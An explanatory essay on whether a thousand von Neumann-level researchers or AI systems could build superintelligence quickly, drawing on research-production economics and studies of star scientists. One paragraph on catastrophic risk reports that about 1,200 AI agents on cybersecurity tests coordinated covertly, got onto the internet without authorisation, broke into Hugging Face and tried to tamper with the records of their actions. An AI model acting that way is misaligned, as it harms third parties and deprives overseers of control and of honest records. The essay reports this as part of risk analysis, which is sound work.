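# Would a Thousand von Neumanns Build Superintelligence Quickly?

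## The thought experiment and its versions

The thousand von Neumanns are a thought experiment about what limits the pace of artificial intelligence (AI) research. Suppose a few hundred or a few thousand researchers, each as able as the mathematician John von Neumann, worked on AI. Would they need only months or a few years to build a superintelligence, an intellect that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every field of thought? Or would something other than talent hold them back, such as a shortage of chips for experiments or the difficulty of finding out whether their ideas work?

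AI companies are trying to automate their own research, and success would give them something like a thousand von Neumanns, but on a larger scale. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, consider the point at which AI systems do AI research at expert level for roughly what today's systems cost to run. The chips that a single leading company already has could then sustain the equivalent of at least millions of top human researchers, compared with the thousands such companies employ now. The thought experiment isolates one part of that prospect, the value of extra talent when the stock of chips is fixed.

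### Why von Neumann

Von Neumann (1903–1957) grew up in Budapest. In 1926 he received a diploma in chemical engineering in Zürich and a doctorate in mathematics in Budapest, and in 1933 he became one of the first six professors of mathematics at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton. The mathematician Paul Halmos, his former assistant, credits him in *The Legend of John von Neumann* (1973) with important contributions to quantum physics, logic, meteorology, war, computing and, through game theory, economics.

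Von Neumann's speed impressed his colleagues most. George Pólya, who taught him, recalled that if he mentioned an unsolved problem in a lecture, von Neumann was likely to come up afterwards with the complete solution on a slip of paper. Halmos recalled attending a lecture in which von Neumann wondered aloud whether four possible cases could all occur. The audience, who knew the subject, needed about ten seconds to check. Von Neumann needed two, and was well into his next point before they caught up. Halmos warns that many of the other stories about him are undocumented and unverifiable.

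The neuroscientist Erik Hoel, in his newsletter The Intrinsic Perspective, thinks von Neumann's reputation is exaggerated, though he does not dispute that von Neumann was a genius. Von Neumann had private tutors throughout his childhood, including several well-known mathematicians, and wrote his first paper with one of them. The "von Neumann architecture", the usual layout of a computer with program and data in one memory, owes much to the engineers J. Presper Eckert and John Mauchly. A colleague circulated the report on their planned machine with only von Neumann's name on it. Eugene Wigner, the Nobel laureate who had known von Neumann since school, judged Einstein's mind "more penetrating and more original" than von Neumann's.

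If Hoel is right, some of what people admire in von Neumann came from an education that cloning could not reproduce. He was fast, ranged widely, and was very good at formalizing ideas that others had left vague, so a thousand von Neumanns might help a field with ten thousand well-posed problems more than a field that needs one deep intuition. Some people would rather use Alexander Grothendieck as the yardstick, since he rebuilt algebraic geometry despite being famously bad at arithmetic. The choice of person matters less than the level of ability, so a von Neumann-level researcher here means any researcher, human or artificial, whose general scientific ability matches von Neumann's.

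Vernor Vinge, in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), quotes a recollection of a conversation with von Neumann about ever faster technological progress, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race". Vinge adds that von Neumann apparently meant ordinary progress, not the creation of superhuman minds.

### Wei Dai's proposal

An early version of the thought experiment is Wei Dai's *Modest Superintelligences* (2012), a short post on the forum LessWrong. Dai, a computer engineer, was sceptical of attempts to build "friendly AI", a superintelligent AI with reliably good aims. He also knew that some readers doubted that AI could rapidly improve itself. So he proposed creating "modest superintelligences", or MSIs, a plan that did not depend on rapid self-improvement. The larger MSIs consist of whole brain emulations, which are computer simulations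 of a particular person's brain, detailed enough to think as that person did.

| Version | Members | Speed of thought |
|---|---|---|
| MSI-0 | von Neumann himself | human |
| MSI-1 | 10⁵ biological clones at von Neumann's level, educated from birth to work together towards a goal | human |
| MSI-2 | 10¹⁰ emulations of von Neumann, with institutions that keep the group coherent | 10 times human |
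| MSI-3 | 10²⁰ emulations, with better institutions and tools that nobody has yet invented | 1,000 times human |

The goal of MSI-1 could be to build MSI-2. Dai estimated that MSI-1 would cost about $100 billion, comparable to the Apollo programme, assuming $10 million per clone. At that price, $100 billion pays for 10,000 clones, but the 100,000 in his list would cost $1 trillion. In the discussion below the post, Dai uses the figure of 10,000.

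For that money, he argued, a nation would have "a reasonable chance of obtaining an insurmountable lead" in whatever technologies come to matter most, and so of gaining considerable control over the outcome. Dai told one commenter that if an intelligence explosion were possible, a project that won by a small margin could turn that into a big win. He was assuming that an explosion was impossible, so the project had to be far ahead. Later writers suppose that a large group of brilliant researchers would set off an intelligence explosion, whereas Dai saw such a group as the best available substitute for one. He also set no deadline for his clones, and his post gives little direct support to the claim that such a group would work quickly.

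His readers raised practical objections. Human cloning did not work in 2012, and one commenter pointed out that even a method like the one used to clone Dolly the sheep would cause huge numbers of miscarriages, early deaths and damaged children for each success. Another wrote that raising people to cooperate very reliably "seems more fantastical than the intelligence enhancement part". The clones might also be less exceptional than the original, since genes explain only part of extreme talent.

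One reader asked why the world's many educated people are not already a superintelligence, if 10,000 geniuses would amount to one. Dai answered that clones with the same upbringing would share values and so would coordinate better than ordinary colleagues do. He also guessed that the 10,000 most intelligent people alive would achieve much less than 10,000 copies of the single most intelligent, because ability falls so steeply from the first to the ten-thousandth. In support, he cited the length of the "known for" list on von Neumann's Wikipedia page. This is thin evidence for a claim so important to his argument, as another commenter pointed out. Dai said that if he was wrong about how steeply ability falls, he would settle for an "MSI-0.9" that gathered 10,000 top people and set them to work.

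### Clones, digital copies and AI systems

People who discuss the thousand von Neumanns often run together three different groups.

A thousand human clones of von Neumann, or a thousand revived copies of the man himself, would stay fixed in number and think at human speed. Practice and better tools would improve their work without changing the kind of mind they have. It would also take time before they could contribute much, because a clone needs about twenty years to grow up and a revived von Neumann, who died in 1957, would have to learn most of modern computing.

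Digital copies are easier to multiply. A computer can duplicate an emulation together with everything it has learned, so one copy could spend months becoming an expert in chip design and then be copied a hundred times. Faster hardware would also raise the copies' serial speed, which is how fast one mind completes steps that must be done in order. Copying and acceleration don't change the quality of the mind. A von Neumann running at a thousand times human speed would have the same ideas sooner. Each copy also takes up computing power that the group might have used for something else.

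AI systems that match von Neumann share these advantages and have more of their own. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a paper by a group mostly at Google DeepMind, lists the ways in which digital minds gain from more computing power. Identical AI systems can pool what they learn directly, for instance by averaging the adjustments that training makes to each of them, while human colleagues have to rely on speech and writing. The most important difference for the thought experiment is that AI systems can be redesigned, possibly by other AI systems. If the group does this work successfully, it becomes more able. A thousand AI systems might therefore produce a self-sustaining acceleration, in which progress keeps speeding up with no growth in human staff or chips, rather than the one-off gain in talent that a thousand clones would provide.

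AI systems at this level would also be unlikely to come in thousands. One LessWrong post puts its thesis in its title, *The first super-intelligent AGI will be built by a team of 1m Von-Neumann level AGIs*. Training an AI costs far more than running it, so whoever could afford to train the first such system could afford to run a great many copies. ("AGI", artificial general intelligence, usually means an AI that roughly matches people across most intellectual tasks.)

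Two well-known images from the AI industry restate this last version. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, described a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He meant millions of copies of a system smarter than a Nobel laureate in most relevant fields, each working at ten to a hundred times human speed. They could work on any subject, biology above all, and he expected the outside world to slow them down in many places.

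Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, limited his version to AI research. In *From AGI to Superintelligence*, a chapter of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, he asked readers to imagine 100 million automated versions of Alec Radford, the OpenAI researcher behind the early GPT models. To get that number, he made a rough estimate of how fast the chips he expected in 2027 could generate text, then divided it by the speed at which he assumed a person thinks, about 100 tokens (word fragments) a minute. A company could also run fewer copies faster, perhaps a million at about 100 times human speed.

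Aschenbrenner expected such a workforce to compress a decade of algorithmic progress into a year. Algorithmic progress reduces the computing power developers need to train a system to a given capability. He took the existing trend to be about half an order of magnitude a year, roughly a threefold gain, which compounds to a factor of 100,000 over ten years. He settled on a tenfold speed-up, despite a millionfold increase in research effort, because experiments also need computing power, which he called probably the most important bottleneck.

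He thought just about every researcher at OpenAI would agree that with ten Alec Radfords, let alone 100 or 1,000, they could very quickly solve very many of their problems. That is an informed guess about what colleagues who know the work believe, not a measurement of output. The scenario is almost the same as the thousand von Neumanns, but Radford makes the case easier. His reputation rests on AI research itself, so there is no question of whether his talent would carry over.

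### What counts as superintelligence, and as quick

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), uses the word for any intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest. A chess program does not qualify, however well it plays. Bostrom distinguishes three forms, which the reading-group guide *Superintelligence 5* sets out in brief:

- A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, but much faster.
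- A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects whose joint performance far outstrips anything that exists now. It does best on work that its members can split up and do in parallel.
- A quality superintelligence can carry out intellectual tasks that humans in practice cannot, much as humans can do things that other animals cannot, however long the animals try.

Bostrom thought that each form of superintelligence could eventually build the others, so all three have the same "indirect reach" even though they are good at different things at first. The thought experiment is about how long this would take with a thousand von Neumanns. Clones could at most make up a collective superintelligence, and emulations could add speed, but only a redesigned mind has a clear path to the quality form.

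If 10,000 cooperating von Neumanns already count as a collective superintelligence, as Dai's name for them suggests, then superintelligence exists from the day they start work, and the question of how quickly they could build it is trivial. Some of Dai's commenters went further and counted Apple, with its 60,000 employees, as weakly superhuman. Another replied that this stretched the word to mean any powerful organisation.

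Genewein and colleagues avoid this difficulty by requiring a superintelligence to reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on a single problem for ten years, and to do so in perhaps a tenth of the time or less. They allow the experts only the technology of 2010. Otherwise the experts could solve the problem by first building a superintelligence, which is what the researchers in the thought experiment are supposed to do. Under this definition, the thousand von Neumanns are not themselves a superintelligence and would have to build one.

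"Quickly" means within months to a few years after the researchers are trained and at work, so the clones' childhood is not counted. Aschenbrenner thought it strikingly plausible that going from AGI to superintelligence would take less than a year. Chan and colleagues describe advances that would otherwise take years arriving in months or less.

Any such period needs comparing with what would have happened anyway, and AI progress is already fast. Genewein and colleagues multiply the yearly gains from better chips, greater spending on chips and more efficient algorithms, and cautiously estimate a combined gain of about tenfold a year. Five more years at that rate would bring a 100,000-fold gain without the von Neumanns. If superintelligence arrived five years after the thousand began work, they might therefore have contributed little to it.

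The idea that AI could speed up its own development is much older than these estimates. I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on wartime code-breaking, set it out in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, and Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion". The first ultraintelligent machine would then be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

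The term "intelligence explosion" now refers to a rapid rise in AI capability caused by AI systems improving AI systems. A software intelligence explosion is one driven by better algorithms alone, on a fixed stock of chips. Chan and colleagues focus on this kind because a company can put an improved AI system to work on research almost at once, while new chips usually depend on factories that take years to build.

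Whether Good's conclusion follows depends on how much harder each improvement is than the one before. Good also began with a machine that already surpasses every human, while the thought experiment here begins with researchers who only equal one of the best. The question is whether enough researchers at that level could start the process he described.

### Why the answer matters for catastrophic risk

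If superintelligence came soon after AI systems matched the best researchers, people would have little time to test the new systems, agree on rules for them or fix problems. Chan and colleagues, who include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, worry that defences would fall behind the dangers. AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture a vaccine and give it to each recipient. They also expect humans to lose the opportunity and expertise to notice faults as AI systems take over the research. Misaligned systems, whose aims differ from those their developers intended, could then corrupt the training of their successors.

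Companies already struggle to contain the systems they have. Chan and colleagues describe a case in which OpenAI ran roughly 1,200 of its AI agents on cybersecurity tests, each supposedly isolated from the rest. The agents coordinated through a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without authorisation and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They also tried to tamper with the records of their actions. Engineers can study an incident like that and repair the safeguards before the next generation of systems arrives, but only if they have more than a few weeks.

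Chan and colleagues are not certain of any of this. AI systems might become superhuman in a few fields long before they are superhuman in general, which would give society a warning. Automated researchers could also work on safety as well as capability. If limited computing power or the need to check results keeps even a thousand von Neumanns to roughly the present pace, governments and companies will have longer to prepare.

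Chan and colleagues fear that faster research could also let a state turn a modest lead in military research into a decisive one, and that rivals who saw this coming might strike first. Dai had presented such a lead as the main attraction of his plan. One commenter, speaking "from the heart, rather than from the head", told him the clone project sounded totalitarian.

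## How research output depends on talent and other inputs

How much a thousand von Neumanns would speed up AI research depends on what else the research needs. In economics, the marginal return to an input is the extra output from adding a little more of it while everything else stays the same. Amodei, in *Machines of Loving Grace*, gives the example of an air force, which needs both planes and pilots. Once every plane has a pilot, hiring more pilots achieves nothing. He suggests thinking about the "marginal returns to intelligence" in the same way, by asking how much being smarter helps with a given task, and over what period.

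Amodei rejects two extreme answers. He doubts that a superior intelligence would solve every scientific and engineering problem within seconds or days, and he also doubts that it would add very little. He lists five things that can hold a clever mind back:

- **The speed of the outside world.** Cells, animals and hardware work at their own pace, and many experiments have to follow one another because each builds on the last.
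- **Data.** Particle physicists have plenty of ingenious theories but too few accelerator results to choose between them.
- **Complexity.** Some systems are chaotic, and even a very powerful AI could predict them only slightly further ahead than people can now.
- **Human constraints.** Laws, habits and the rules for clinical trials slow down even ideas that work.
- **Physical law.** Nothing travels faster than light, and a square centimetre of chip can hold only so many transistors before they become unreliable.

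AI research avoids some of these limits because it doesn't need animals or clinical trials. But training a system on a given set of chips still takes time, and researchers often need the result of one run before they can design the next.

Amodei expects other inputs to limit what intelligence can achieve much more at first than later, as clever researchers find ways around them. For example, biologists might develop a laboratory method that replaces tests on live animals. A group of von Neumanns that looked disappointing after a month could therefore still look impressive after five years.

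Amodei judges whether the returns to intelligence are high in a field by looking at how its big discoveries came about. In biology, a tiny number of researchers make the most important discoveries, often repeatedly. Many of these discoveries could also have come much earlier. Scientists had known about CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise that they could use it to edit genes. Amodei concludes that having many more talented researchers could raise the rate of such discoveries tenfold or more. This evidence is only suggestive, because people who succeed once also tend to get better laboratories and more money. The test is still useful for AI, because it separates breakthroughs that needed only cleverness, which the von Neumanns could have made sooner, from those that had to wait for bigger computers.

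### The research equation

Economists have a compact way of writing down how research effort turns into progress, which they owe to Charles Jones of Stanford University. Earlier models implied that an economy with more researchers would keep growing faster, but the record of industrialised countries did not fit. Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, proposed a modified model that did. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, apply it to AI. With all research inputs combined into one number, R, the equation is:

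dA/dt = R^λ · A^(1−β)

- **A** is algorithmic efficiency. If developers need half as much training compute as before to reach a given capability, A has doubled.
- **dA/dt** is the speed at which A is rising.
- **R** is the effective research input, which covers people, computing power and anything else the research uses.
- **λ** (lambda) shows how much is lost when many people work at once. If λ is 1, doubling R doubles the speed of progress. If λ is below 1, doubling R achieves less than that, mainly because researchers duplicate one another's work. This loss is the parallelisation penalty.
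- **β** (beta) measures how fast ideas get harder to find.

Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the scale of A with GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. By 2026, better algorithms had cut the training time needed to match GPT-2 at predicting text by a factor of 700. But A does not capture all progress in software. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) distinguishes gains in efficiency from gains in capability, and gives ChatGPT as an example of a gain in capability. OpenAI made ChatGPT by training an existing model to hold useful conversations, and that improvement is hard to express as a saving in compute.

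Dividing both sides of the equation by A gives the growth rate of A as R^λ / A^β. If β were zero, a research team of fixed size could raise A by the same percentage every year, but when β is above zero, that percentage falls as A rises, and the team has to grow to maintain it.

Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, compared research effort with the progress it produced across a range of industries, products and firms. Everywhere they looked, the same amount of effort produced less progress over time. Their best-known example is Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. Sustaining that pace now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s.

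A later review, *The Past and Future of Economic Growth* (Jones, 2021), reports that these findings imply a β of about 0.2 for Moore's law, 3 for the American economy as a whole, and 6 or 7 for corn and soybeans. If λ is 1, each doubling of A multiplies the effort needed to keep A growing at the same rate by 2^β. This means about 15% more effort for chips, eight times as much for the whole economy, and 64 to 128 times as much for the crops. Chips have the lowest β even though they needed 18 times the researchers, because chip density doubled about twenty times over that period and the extra effort per doubling was small.

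For AI, the figures Cunningham and colleagues use suggest a β of about 1. Algorithmic efficiency has roughly tripled each year, and so have the staff and chips used in research, so each doubling of efficiency has required roughly doubling those inputs. They call their calculation very rough. Other estimates put the yearly gain in efficiency as high as tenfold, which would lower β to about a half if inputs still tripled each year.

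The value of β determines how long a single gain in talent keeps progress fast. Suppose A was tripling every year until a fixed group of von Neumanns arrived and made progress five times as fast. Suppose also that λ and β are both 1, and that the company stops adding other staff and chips. Further gains get harder as A rises, and once A has risen fivefold, it is again growing at the rate it was before the von Neumanns arrived. A takes about nine months to rise that much, compared with about eighteen at the old pace. After that, growth is slower than it was before they came, though still faster than it would be if they left.

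Jones makes a similar point about education when he asks whether growth could come from better researchers instead of more of them. If each year of schooling makes a researcher 5% more productive, twenty years of schooling produce a much better researcher, but they do not make researchers better every year from then on. He calls this one-time gain a "level effect". Level effects can still be large and slow to fade. In one of his calculations, growth has jumped to 2% a year in an economy whose long-run rate is 1%. Half of the excess disappears within 14 years if β is 3, but only after about 200 years if β is 0.2.

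A fixed group of clones would have a level effect of this kind, though AI researchers that could improve themselves might escape the limit.

### Labour and computing power

The equation so far treats R as a single quantity, which hides the problem of planes and pilots. A common way to separate the inputs is to write R in terms of labour, L, and research compute, K, the computing power used for experiments:

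R = (½L^ρ + ½K^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ−1)/σ

L and K both start at 1, so an L of 3 means that labour has tripled. The elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), measures how well one input can replace the other. More exactly, if chips become 1% more expensive relative to researchers, a laboratory that minimises its costs will raise its ratio of researchers to chips by σ%. For planes and pilots, σ is close to zero. If σ were infinite, researchers could replace chips at a constant rate, however few chips remained.

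When σ is exactly 1, the formula becomes the square root of L times K, and extra labour always increases R, though by less and less. When σ is below 1, a fixed stock of chips sets a limit that R cannot exceed, however much labour is added.

In an example with invented numbers, a laboratory with 4,000 researchers gains 1,000 von Neumanns and no new chips. If each newcomer is worth 10 ordinary researchers, the laboratory has the equivalent of 14,000, and its labour has risen 3.5-fold. If each is worth 100, it has the equivalent of 104,000, a 26-fold rise. This rise in effective work is the labour uplift. The progress multiplier is the factor by which algorithmic progress speeds up as a result. If λ is 1, assumed here for simplicity, the multiplier equals the new value of R.

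| σ | Multiplier if each is worth 10 | Multiplier if each is worth 100 | Ceiling with unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.6 | 1.9 | 2 |
| 0.83 | 1.8 | 3.9 | 32 |
| 1 | 1.9 | 5.1 | none |
| 2 | 2.1 | 9.3 | none |

The top row shows how a ceiling arises. When σ is 0.5, ρ is −1, and the formula becomes R = 1/(½/L + ½/K). With L at 26 and K at 1, the labour term is about 0.02 and the compute term is 0.5, so R is 1/0.52, or about 1.9. An infinite supply of von Neumanns would reduce the labour term to zero, which would raise R only to 2.

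A large speed-up needs both exceptional talent and a way to use it without many more chips. When σ is 0.5, progress speeds up by a factor of 1.6 if each von Neumann is worth 10 ordinary researchers, and by 1.9 if each is worth 100. When σ is 2 and each is worth 100, the factor is 9.3. The value of σ matters much less if each is worth only 10, because labour then rises too little for a shortage of chips to make much difference.

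The ceiling rises steeply as σ approaches 1. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), which applies the same formula to AI research, calculates limits that correspond to 4 when σ is 0.67, 32 when it is 0.83 and 1,024 when it is 0.91. A laboratory may still fall far short of the ceiling. At a σ of 0.83, even the more able von Neumanns in the example reach only 3.9.

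The formula's two weights of one half are also an assumption, and changing them can change the answer a great deal. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, a post by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, takes σ to be close to 1 and gives labour a weight of 0.55 and compute 0.45. It also treats a split of 0.7 and 0.3, in either direction, as somewhat plausible. Across that range, a 26-fold rise in labour would speed up progress by a factor of 2.7 to 9.8. Even these figures may be generous, because the post measures labour by how fast each employee works, and it values extra speed well above extra people. A λ below 1 would lower all the multipliers in the table. If λ were 0.5, for instance, the 5.1 would become 2.3.

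There are good reasons not to rely heavily on this formula. Economists devised it to describe how workers and machinery produce goods, and Forethought points out that estimates of σ typically come from data in which the ratio of labour to capital varies only about twofold. A 26-fold rise is far outside that range.

Those estimates also describe the effect of adding workers, not of making them smarter. In the example, a von Neumann counts as 100 ordinary researchers. But if he chose experiments so well that the laboratory learned twice as much from each one, the effect would be like doubling K. With σ at 0.5, the multiplier would rise from 1.9 to 3.7, which is more than unlimited labour could achieve without that improvement. The case that genius can overcome a shortage of chips is therefore much stronger if it rests on geniuses wasting less computing power than if it rests on their doing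 more work in a day.

Forethought notes that estimates of σ tend to be higher over longer periods, perhaps because firms gradually find ways of working that suit the inputs they have. Amodei expects a similar pattern for intelligence. Human clones might need years to reorganise a laboratory around abundant talent, whereas Forethought thinks fast digital researchers could do it in days or weeks.

Cunningham and colleagues do not commit to a particular formula. They think the right one depends on the returns to intelligence and on how humans and AI systems differ, and that both are poorly understood. They also consider the attempts so far to measure σ for AI research inconclusive.

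### From better algorithms to more capable AI

Even a large gain in algorithmic efficiency would speed up AI progress as a whole by a smaller factor, because capability also depends on the computing power used in training. GPT-3, for example, was basically a bigger version of GPT-2, but it could write working code and translate between languages, while GPT-2 mostly produced incoherent text. Cunningham and colleagues multiply algorithmic efficiency (A) by training compute, so a tenfold increase in either has the same effect.

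Redwood Research attributes about two-thirds of AI progress to better algorithms and one-third to larger training runs. It estimates that if everyone at a company worked four times as fast, algorithmic progress would be about 2.15 times as fast. Training runs would keep growing at their old pace, so AI progress overall would be only about 1.75 times as fast. Applying the same weights to the 5.1 in the table gives 3.7. The effect is smaller still when AI speeds up only part of the labour. *My picture of the present in AI* estimates that engineering work is 1.6 times as fast with AI, but that AI progress is only 1.15 to 1.2 times as fast.

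These figures assume that the company keeps buying chips for ever larger training runs. If its stock of chips stopped growing, as in the thought experiment, the third of progress that Redwood Research attributes to scaling would stop. A company whose algorithmic progress became 1.6 times as fast would then improve its AI at almost the same rate as before the von Neumanns arrived.

A fixed stock of chips could also make the new algorithms less useful. Cunningham and colleagues cite work by Hans Gundlach and others to argue that past improvements in algorithms have helped large training runs much more than small ones. In the extreme case they describe, each improvement needs a matching increase in training compute, so a company that stopped adding chips would eventually gain nothing from better algorithms. But they also suggest that the pattern may exist because companies kept building larger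 systems, which led researchers to find methods that suit them. Von Neumanns who knew that no more chips were coming would have a reason to look for methods that work without additional chips.

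## How much exceptional researchers add

The example in the previous section valued each von Neumann at 10 or 100 ordinary researchers, and both numbers were invented. Counts of papers and citations make figures of that size look reasonable. Studies of what happens when top scientists join a field, leave it or die mostly find smaller effects, though many leave out the scientists' own work and measure only their influence on other people.

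### Skewed output

Alfred Lotka, an American statistician, counted the publications of chemists and physicists in *The Frequency Distribution of Scientific Productivity* (1926). He found that the number of authors with n papers was roughly 1/n² of the number with one, so for every hundred authors with one paper there was about one with ten. About 60% of authors had only one paper. In *Little Science, Big Science* (1963), the historian Derek de Solla Price proposed a more extreme rule, that half of all papers come from a group whose size is the square root of the total number of authors. In a field of 10,000 people, 100 would write as much as the other 9,900 combined, or 99 times as much per person on average. Later checks have mostly found output less concentrated than Price's rule predicts.

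Citations are also distributed very unequally. In *Global Citation Inequality Is on the Rise* (2021), Nielsen and Andersen studied about four million scientists and found that the most-cited 1% received 21% of citations in 2015, up from 14% in 2000. In 2015, scientists in the top 1% therefore averaged about 26 times as many citations as other scientists.

Luck explains only part of this. In *Quantifying the Evolution of Individual Scientific Impact*, Sinatra, Wang and colleagues (2016) found that a scientist's most-cited paper is equally likely to fall anywhere in the sequence of their papers. They also found that each scientist has a personal factor, called Q, that raises or lowers the impact of everything they publish and hardly changes over a career.

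A stable Q could reflect talent, but it could also reflect a good laboratory or a famous name. The sociologist Robert Merton argued in *The Matthew Effect in Science* (1968) that well-known scientists get more credit than unknown ones for similar work. In *Status, Quality, and Attention* (2011), Simcoe and Waguespack measured the effect of names among engineers who write internet standards. When submissions were unusually numerous, the emails announcing new proposals replaced some authors' names with "et al." Simcoe and Waguespack compared proposals whose eminent authors were visible with those whose eminent authors were hidden, and estimated that names alone could explain up to three-quarters of high-status authors' advantage in getting proposals published. The advantage from names disappeared for proposals that had already passed a screening and received closer scrutiny.

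Rivals also often reach the same result soon afterwards. Ogburn and Thomas's *Are Inventions Inevitable?* (1922) lists 148 inventions and discoveries that several people made independently. In September 1930, von Neumann heard Kurt Gödel announce the first incompleteness theorem, which shows that any consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic can neither prove nor disprove some statements. By November von Neumann had derived a second theorem, that such a system cannot prove its own consistency, and wrote to tell Gödel, who had already submitted a paper containing it. If Gödel had stopped after the first theorem, von Neumann would have supplied the second only weeks later.

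A discoverer's contribution is the time between their result and the date when someone else would have found it. This can be far less than their share of the credit suggests, but the thought experiment is about time. Suppose a genius makes each of ten discoveries six months faster than anyone else could, and each discovery depends on the last. The tenth then arrives five years early. If the discoveries are independent, each arrives only six months early.

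### Arrivals, departures and deaths

Economists have looked for events that moved top scientists for reasons unrelated to how well their fields were doing. The Nazi government began dismissing Jewish academics in 1933, and many went to the United States. *German Jewish Émigrés and US Invention* (Moser, Voena and Waldinger, 2014) compares US patenting in the research fields of émigré chemists with US patenting in the fields of other German chemists. After 1933, patents by US inventors rose by 31% in the émigré fields relative to the others.

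That is a big effect for a small group of professors to have on whole fields of a large country's industry. But most of it came from new inventors entering those fields, and the inventors already there did not become more productive. An influx of von Neumanns might also draw talented people into AI research, though AI companies already recruit such people heavily, so fewer may be left to attract. Newcomers also take years to train.

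In *Bombs, Brains, and Science* (2016), Fabian Waldinger, one of the three economists, later compared how German and Austrian science departments were affected by losing scientists to the dismissals and facilities to Allied bombing. Losing 10% of its scientists reduced a department's output by 0.2 standard deviations, and the damage lasted for decades, while losing 10% of its facilities reduced output by only 0.05 standard deviations, and the department recovered. Losing star scientists did much more harm than losing ordinary ones, because stars attract other good scientists.

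This is good evidence that talent was the scarcer input in 1930s physics, chemistry and mathematics. It is weaker evidence about AI companies, because their research depends on expensive chips more than mathematics ever depended on buildings.

The collapse of the Soviet Union produced an influx closer to the one in the thought experiment. More than 1,000 Soviet mathematicians emigrated, about a third of them to the United States. Soviet mathematics had developed in partial isolation and was strong in different areas from American mathematics, so some American mathematicians suddenly faced many new competitors while others faced very few. Borjas and Doran (2012), in *The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians*, found that Americans whose work overlapped with the newcomers' published less afterwards. These Americans were also more likely to move to a lower-ranked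 institution or stop publishing, and less likely to write an outstandingly cited paper. The Soviets' papers roughly made up for this decline, and Borjas and Doran found no sign that they greatly increased the total number of papers.

The likely reason is that American universities did not create many more posts, and journals did not print many more pages. Chips could be a similar limit in an AI laboratory. A thousand von Neumanns would then take computing time from other researchers, and the laboratory would gain only to the extent that they used it better. The number of papers published is a poor measure of that gain, because limited journal space caps it however good the mathematics becomes.

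In *Superstar Extinction*, Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang (2010) studied the sudden deaths of 112 eminent life scientists. The quality-adjusted output of the scientists' co-authors fell by 5% to 8% and stayed down. It fell most among co-authors who worked on similar ideas, so the stars seem to have helped mainly through their ideas, and less through their contacts or physical presence. The 5% to 8% leaves out the star's own work, but it suggests that a genius makes close colleagues only slightly more productive.

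A second study of such deaths found a drawback to having stars in a field. In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (2019), Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin followed the fields of 452 life scientists who died while still active. Former collaborators published less in the field afterwards, but outsiders published about 8% more, and a disproportionate number of the outsiders' papers became highly cited. Outsiders seem to have been reluctant to challenge a field's living leader. A thousand copies of one man could dominate AI research far more completely, and if they were all wrong about which approach was promising, few people would be in a position to correct them.

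Mathematics offers the best test of whether early talent predicts later discoveries. In *Invisible Geniuses*, Agarwal and Gaule (2020) traced the careers of 4,710 people who competed in the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils, between 1981 and 2000. Each extra point, out of 42, was associated with about 2.6% more mathematics papers and 4.5% more citations. If those percentages compound, a contestant with a perfect score would write about three times as many papers and receive about six times as many citations as one who scored zero. These are large differences within a group who were all already among the best young mathematicians in their countries.

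The difference is even larger for the most exceptional work. Agarwal and Gaule calculate that an Olympiad gold medallist is 50 times as likely to win a Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, as someone with a doctorate from a top-ten department. A prize goes to whoever comes first, so a moderate advantage in ability can produce a much larger one in medals. The sixfold difference in citations is probably closer to what a laboratory would gain on everyday problems, but the fiftyfold difference matters more if progress depends on a few breakthroughs that hardly anyone could make.

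### Meta's superintelligence laboratory

Within AI, the closest thing to an experiment began in the summer of 2025, when Meta spent heavily on talent to try to take the lead. Its Llama 4 models had disappointed that spring. In June it paid $14.3 billion for 49% of the data company Scale AI and put its chief executive, Alexandr Wang, in charge of a new group, Meta Superintelligence Labs. The Wall Street Journal reported in August that Meta had hired more than 50 AI researchers and engineers, many of them from OpenAI, Google and Apple, before it paused recruitment. The New York Times reported that one 24-year-old researcher had accepted a package worth about $250 million over four years.

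The group released its first model in April 2026 (Meta, *Introducing Muse Spark*). A much stronger one, Muse Wonder, followed in October. Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026) says the overhaul began fourteen months earlier and reports leading results on several tests of personal and professional agents.

On a broader measure, Meta was still behind. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, combines results in coding, science, office work and general knowledge into one index. In late October, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 led with 58, followed by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with 57, Google's best model with 50 and the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro with 46. *Meta's Muse Ember is the cheapest model scoring 36*, an Artificial Analysis article from November (2026), gives a score of 44 for Meta's best model, Muse Wonder. That score does not cover Muse Wonder Full, a larger version that Meta also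 sells. Meta did better on cost, as its small model, Muse Ember, matched Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 at about a third of the cost per task.

About 50 of the most sought-after people in the field brought a struggling Meta back into contention in little over a year, but did not put it ahead. This is hard to credit to talent alone, because Meta also trained Muse Wonder in a new data centre that draws about a gigawatt of power. Catching up is also easier than leading, since recruits from other companies already know which methods worked there.

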